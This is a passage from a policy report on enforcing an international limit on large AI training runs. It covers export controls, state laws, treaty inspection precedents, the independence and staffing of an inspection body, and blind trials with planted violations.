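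The maximum civil fine for an export control violation is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to a lawyers' guide published by Mondaq. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. If BIS treated the example site's chips, worth about $620 million, as a single unlicensed transfer, the civil fine could reach $1.24 billion. That is more than the $800 million needed for deterrence, but the operator would be fined for having the wrong customer rather than for the run.

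To prevent an imminent violation, a senior BIS official can also issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days without a prior hearing. BIS can renew it. The order works like the emergency orders in aviation, except that it stops the delivery of new chips but does not shut down installed ones.

A committee of several government departments adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. One department can therefore keep a company on the list, much as one permanent member of the Security Council could bring back the sanctions on Iran. This prevents sanctions from lapsing when departments disagree, but a company listed by mistake may have to wait a long time to be removed.

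BIS investigates companies and imposes most civil penalties itself, so it too is a fused body. It is also open to political pressure, as in the earlier episode when its staff needed approval before contacting Nvidia. BIS announced that the November rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also speaks for the US in its AI talks with China. Beijing could easily conclude that enforcement will depend on how those talks go, so BIS is a poor candidate for judging violations of a shared rule.

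The US government can pressure other governments as well as companies. The Vanguard USA reported that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and could respond with import restrictions. That threat would be more credible against Malaysia than against China, which can retaliate.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS better information about installed chips by directing it to require a way of tracking the location of exported advanced chips. As introduced in 2025, the bill also required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had moved elsewhere or been tampered with. By autumn 2026 it had not become law, but according to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version.

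John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected on behalf of the chip industry that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). The association's members also have a commercial interest in avoiding the cost and reassuring foreign customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that some remote reporting is possible, though its location data may be too coarse to find a particular building.

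Location tracking would help inspectors most with the 120 missing chips in the earlier example. Inspectors would know where to look if those chips reported from another city, and would at least have a reason to visit if the chips stopped reporting. But the 20,000 chips in the March example never left their declared building, so their location would look normal throughout the run.

### State laws and the White House accord

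California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties, such as publishing their safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

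This links the amount of compute to a legal penalty, but only weakly. The March run is about a tenth of the size that would bring its developer under the law. Even for a larger run, a $1 million fine is half a per cent of the $200 million value of the run in the earlier example. The law is better at making companies disclose problems than at stopping a run they have decided to carry out.

Some states also use auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, and California followed with laws on AI auditors in September 2026. An annual audit can expose a false declaration from an earlier month, but it comes too late to stop a run. An audit can lead to enforcement only if it reaches someone with the power to act and the law requires a response. The US Secretary of Transportation's duty to answer safety recommendations is a modest version of such a requirement.

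The White House accord of September 2026 does not meet that standard. Its signatories promised to hire external auditors and to find and fix safety problems. But the accord does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, as Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in Delo. The government's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator. If an auditor discovered the March run and told the company's board, the accord would allow the board to do nothing about it.

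Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. Auditors would then have one less reason to be lenient, because the company could no longer replace a strict one. The EU faces a similar question about the outside experts who test the most capable models, and the AI Office held a workshop on it, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A US agency that received the audits would also need staff to check them. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

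An American operator that kept its model private could probably carry out the March run without breaking any of the rules in the next table. None of those rules requires an operator to declare a run and obtain approval, as the example does.

| Regime | Trigger | Access | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Penalty | Main gap for a rule on training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Documents, evaluation of the model | Commission, with warnings from the scientific panel | Commission, with appeal to the EU courts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the EU market | No meters at data centres; disputed reach before release |
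| US export controls | Restricted customers with access to more than 12 million TPP | Customer checks, suppliers' records, visits with the host government's cooperation | BIS and suppliers | BIS; courts in criminal cases | Fines, prison, loss of access to American chips | No limit on the size of a run |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Companies' own reports | Companies and state officials | Courts, after a suit by the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines too small to deter a large run |
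| White House accord | A company's signature | Whatever the company gives its auditor | External auditor | The company | None | No duty to inform a regulator |

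## Setting up, staffing and testing the body

China is very unlikely to let BIS or the European Commission inspect its data centres, so an international rule on training runs needs other inspectors. States could inspect each other, create a new agency, give the job to an existing agency or link their national regulators in a network.

### What past treaties chose

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, states used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report automatically,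 eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

The researchers see a strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectors. Mutual inspection does become unwieldy as membership grows, since two states must arrange inspections in two directions and 20 states would have to arrange them in 380. Still, the figure is only 47.4 per cent, so negotiators of multilateral treaties often chose something else. The figures also describe what governments chose, not which inspections caught cheating. Institutions may use more remote monitoring simply because the IAEA monitors nuclear plants that run for decades.

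The database contains ten clauses that protect satellites and other national means of surveillance from interference, all of them in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend including such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty. States could then keep checking each other's power lines and building sites from space, regardless of who employs the inspectors.

### Mutual inspection at Votkinsk

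The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gates around the clock, but they could not go inside. They could measure and scan railcars large enough to hold a banned missile, and could have a missile's canister opened eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

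In March 1990 the two sides disagreed over the American X-ray scanner, according to another chapter of the history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials had raised concerns about its safety and about how the Americans stored the recordings. The inspectors watched one railcar for more than a week while the two governments conferred. On 9 March the Soviet side removed it without a scan, although inspectors did look inside the canister. The Soviet side also sent out two more railcars unscanned. The US Secretary of State protested, a team of experts from both countries spent five days at the site, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The monitoring continued until 31 May 2001, according to the American defence agency DTRA.

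Votkinsk shows that two rival states can tolerate each other's inspectors for 13 years, even while one of the states collapses. But with no neutral referee, the scanner dispute took most of a month, long enough for the example site to complete two training runs. Monitoring the gates also works better for missiles than for AI models, which can be sent out over a cable.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes going much further than Votkinsk. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article argues that this needs no new technology and that companies would lose little, because states can already steal most of their secrets. That may be true of some secrets, but a government that suspects theft can try to prevent it, whereas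 this proposal would require it to hand the material over. Chatham House, a British think tank, says that China can't accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes.

### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" that could inspect and audit work on superintelligence. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, replied that the IAEA model had already failed.

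Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a more detailed case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more peaceful uses than nuclear technology and no ingredient that governments can control as tightly as plutonium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. They also say that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They prefer to build on existing institutions and standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

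Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers three common criticisms. He responds to the complaint that states don't agree on the danger by saying that testing models will produce the missing evidence. He says that although AI may be software, training it takes expensive equipment and a lot of energy. He also cites assessments that the IAEA has been remarkably successful at monitoring and at building agreement on safeguards.

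His second reply works well for very large runs, which are all that the example rule covers, but it doesn't answer the point that a model's value rises gradually with compute. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays within the rule and gets a model nearly as good as one at the limit, so crossing the limit matters less than building a first bomb. However, a cheat who wants a large advantage needs a large run, which gives inspectors more time to find that run.

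Political rivalry alone doesn't rule out an agency. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments founded the IAEA in 1957, during a tense phase of the Cold War. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, not of the nuclear powers' arsenals. An AI body would have to inspect the two leading powers, so Votkinsk is the closer precedent.

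In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) concludes from cases in Iran, Syria and Russia that inspectors provide information governments need, but that enforcement depends on the major powers and an agreement can weaken when one of them changes its mind. He therefore suggests treating an AI agreement as a way to gain time for safety research, not as a permanent barrier.

| Who inspects | Main advantage | Main weakness |
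|---|---|---|
| States inspect each other | Each side trusts its own inspectors | No neutral party to settle disputes; impractical with many members |
| A new agency | Rules and staff chosen for AI | Takes years to build |
| An existing agency, such as the IAEA | Already has laboratories, legal status and experience | Few AI engineers; brings its old political disputes along |
| A network of national regulators | Can start early and use national law | Each regulator checks its own country's companies |

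Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new agency and advise against giving the IAEA extra duties. A network would also struggle to include China on equal terms, because the country has no central AI safety body. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that its cyberspace regulator and several ministries share the work.

A new agency modelled partly on the Votkinsk inspections would suit the example rule best. Each team would include an American inspector, a Chinese inspector and at least one from a third country. The United States and China would see the evidence for themselves, and if their inspectors disagreed, those from third countries could report what happened. National regulators would collect declarations and enforce orders at home.

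### Protecting the inspectors' independence

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to assess who controls AI companies. The paper's test of independence is who can remove the members and who pays them.

The chemical weapons body, the OPCW, failed the first part of this test in April 2002. The United States accused the OPCW's first head, José Bustani, of mismanagement and pressed for his removal. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then he had a successor. The head of an AI inspection body should serve a single term of about seven years, so that nobody can offer or threaten to withhold a second one. Members should be able to remove the head only after a tribunal finds serious misconduct or incapacity, whereas the MIRI draft lets them do so at any time.

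Funding needs the same protection. For organisations that test AI models, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the testers. The paper cites the credit rating agencies before 2008, when banks paid for their own ratings and could go elsewhere if they disliked the result. An inspection body could charge a fixed fee for every declared chip and keep two years' spending in reserve. If a government then withheld its companies' fees, the body could keep operating for more than two years.

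Inspectors need immunity from arrest and lawsuits for their official work, or a state could detain the team that found its hidden chips. Immunity shouldn't protect an inspector who sells a company's secrets. Member states should make such leaks a crime under their own laws, and the body's head should have to waive immunity when an independent judge finds credible evidence of a leak.

Conflicts of interest will be common because many qualified people have worked for AI companies and own their shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that bars evaluators from judging a company if they or their immediate family hold its shares. They would also ban testing organisations from selling advice to the companies they test. For compute inspectors, the shareholding rule should also cover competitors, since an inspector with shares in one AI company could profit from halting another's training run.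 Inspectors should not inspect a former employer for at least two years after leaving it.

Intelligence agencies can help inspectors find hidden sites, but they can also use inspectors as cover. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission in Iraq, to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. UNSCOM had relied on experts on loan from governments. Its successor hired its own staff, and an AI body should do the same. The body can accept tips from states, but it should log each one, give nothing in return beyond the findings all members receive, and never base a finding on a tip it hasn't checked.

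The body itself could also abuse its powers. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints, as the American overseer of company auditors does. Reviewers could examine 20 of the body's cases a year, chosen this way, along with the log of who opened which sealed records. If they found a serious failure, the team involved would get no new cases until it had corrected the problem.

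### How many inspectors 200 sites need

The estimate below uses the earlier assumptions of about 100 special inspections a year after harmless incidents and ten after confirmed alarms. It also assumes four tips a year about hidden sites, with ten visits per tip to disguise its source. The day counts include travel and report writing.

| Task | Assumption | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | 200 sites × 4 visits × 4 inspectors × 5 days | 16,000 |
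| Special inspections | 110 inspections × 8 inspectors × 8 days | 7,040 |
| Visits after tips | 40 visits × 6 inspectors × 5 days | 1,200 |
| Care of meters and seals | 200 sites × 10 days | 2,000 |
| Total | | 26,240 |

If each inspector spends 110 days a year on these tasks and the rest on training, analysis and leave, the body needs 26,240 / 110 = 239 inspectors. It also needs ten desks to monitor incoming data, each covering 20 sites. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about 5.5 people, so ten desks take 55. Another 20 people for second reviews bring the technical staff to 314. Staff for law, translation, computing and administration add 50% to that number, for a total of about 470.

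The number of visits affects this result most. Visiting sites monthly instead of quarterly would take another 291 inspectors. Keeping two inspectors at every site around the clock would take 2,200, and stationing 30 at every site, as at Votkinsk, would take 6,000. For comparison, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, while this plan provides more than four visits a year to each AI site.

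On average, about 2.4 special inspections would be under way at any time, but if they begin at random, more than five will overlap on about 13 days a year. The body should therefore keep five teams of eight on call, based in different regions so that they don't lose a day to travel.

At an assumed $250,000 per employee, including pay, travel and equipment, the body would cost about $118 million a year. That is somewhat more than the combined budgets of the main American and British agencies for testing AI, although they test models rather than inspect data centres. For the four million chips assumed earlier, it comes to about $30 per chip a year, or 0.1 per cent of the price of an H100.

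The body may find it harder to recruit people than to raise money. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most inspectors don't need those engineers' skills, because technicians can check serial numbers and accountants can compare inventories. But the body will need some people who can tell when a developer's account of a training run makes no sense. Paying 40 of them $500,000 instead of $130,000 would add about $15 million a year to the budget. It would probably also cause resentment among colleagues on the ordinary pay scale.

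Tenure limits make the shortage worse. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. With the same limit, the AI body would have to replace at least 45 of its 314 technical staff every year. The limit brings in people with recent knowledge, which is valuable in a fast-changing field, but it also means inspectors will soon be looking for work, perhaps at a company they inspect. Twelve-year contracts and a paid year between leaving the body and joining such a company would reduce both problems.

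### Trials with planted violations

The test-ban treaty organisation has practised inspections even though its treaty isn't in force. In its 2014 exercise in Jordan, inspectors spent about five weeks searching up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear test by an invented country. The planners kept the scenario secret from the inspectors. Such an exercise also tests routine tasks, such as getting tonnes of equipment through customs.

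Britain and Norway practised how a state without nuclear weapons could help check that another state was dismantling a warhead, a problem similar to protecting secrets while inspecting a data centre. In a 2009 exercise, they swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear power and British experts played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons, with radioactive cobalt standing in for the warhead's nuclear material. They also built a measuring device that showed only a red or green light, so that inspectors could check an object without learning its design. American and Chinese teams could also swap roles, with each first trying to hide a training run from the other and then trying to find one.

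Large exercises are too rare to measure how often inspectors make mistakes, so the body needs many small tests that its staff can't recognise as tests. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that outside providers test evaluators' skills, as they do in forensic laboratories, and where possible hide the tests among real cases. At a volunteer data centre, a separate test team could move 120 chips to a storeroom, change a few log entries or disguise a short training run as customer requests.

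An operator caught cheating might claim that its violation was only a test. The test team should therefore give an outside judge a sealed description of each test before it begins. The judge would open it only after the inspectors had reached a conclusion, but before anyone issued a finding or ordered a halt.

Running more tests gives a more precise measure of inspectors' accuracy. If inspectors find 18 of 20 planted violations, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 per cent. If they find 54 of 60, the range narrows to about 80 to 95 per cent. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of checks on compliant sites produce false alarms, they would need about 300 such checks with no false alarms.

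The body should publish these rates for each method, including the failures, but withhold the details of any disguise that worked until it has found a remedy. The results will still somewhat overstate the inspectors' ability, because a test team doesn't have a government's money or its motive to cheat. Offering the team a prize for each violation the inspectors miss would give it more reason to try.

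### Starting on public clusters

The first tests don't need a treaty. Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing clusters would publish readings of their chips' power use, clock speed and temperature, along with a record of what each chip was doing. Researchers need such labelled data to develop and compare detectors. AI companies operate at a large enough scale to produce it but probably won't reveal what their chips were doing, while independent researchers willing to share that information lack the chips. Public projects that train open models can provide both the scale and the openness.

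One candidate is Alps, a Swiss cluster used to train the open model Apertus. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, which makes it large enough for the first real test of the building meter described earlier. As soon as possible, it should add meters that its operator can't falsify. But volunteers will mostly be organisations that nobody suspects, and a company could volunteer in order to argue that binding checks are unnecessary.

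The body could then gain powers in stages:

| Stage | What inspectors do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public clusters | Compare detectors on work of a known kind | Detectors recognise ordinary training in a real building |
| 2. Volunteer data centres | Carry out mock inspections and blind trials | They find at least 54 of 60 planted violations |
| 3. All declared sites, without penalties | Send confidential findings to the operator and its government | Second tests reject 29 false alarms in a row |
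| 4. Short orders | Preserve records, slow links, halt runs for up to three days | Outside reviewers find no serious failure for a year |
| 5. Full powers | Issue findings that can lead to lasting measures | |

The condition for leaving the third stage guards against causes that produce a false alarm in both tests. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one in ten false alarms have such a cause, inspectors need to see a second test reject about 29 in a row. At 24 false alarms a year, that takes more than 14 months.

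Belfield proposes a similar gradual path, from joint testing of models to trial audits of data centres. He notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the stages take time. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Governments might agree on a text by then, but the last three conditions alone would take well over two years to meet.

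A state that doesn't want inspections could use the trials to delay them indefinitely. Each stage should therefore begin automatically when the published results meet its condition, unless a majority of members votes to wait. The volunteer stage also needs an end date. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body that would dissolve, and announce that it had done so, if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. A similar clause here would stop governments from citing the inspection body as evidence of oversight when nobody had volunteered to be inspected.
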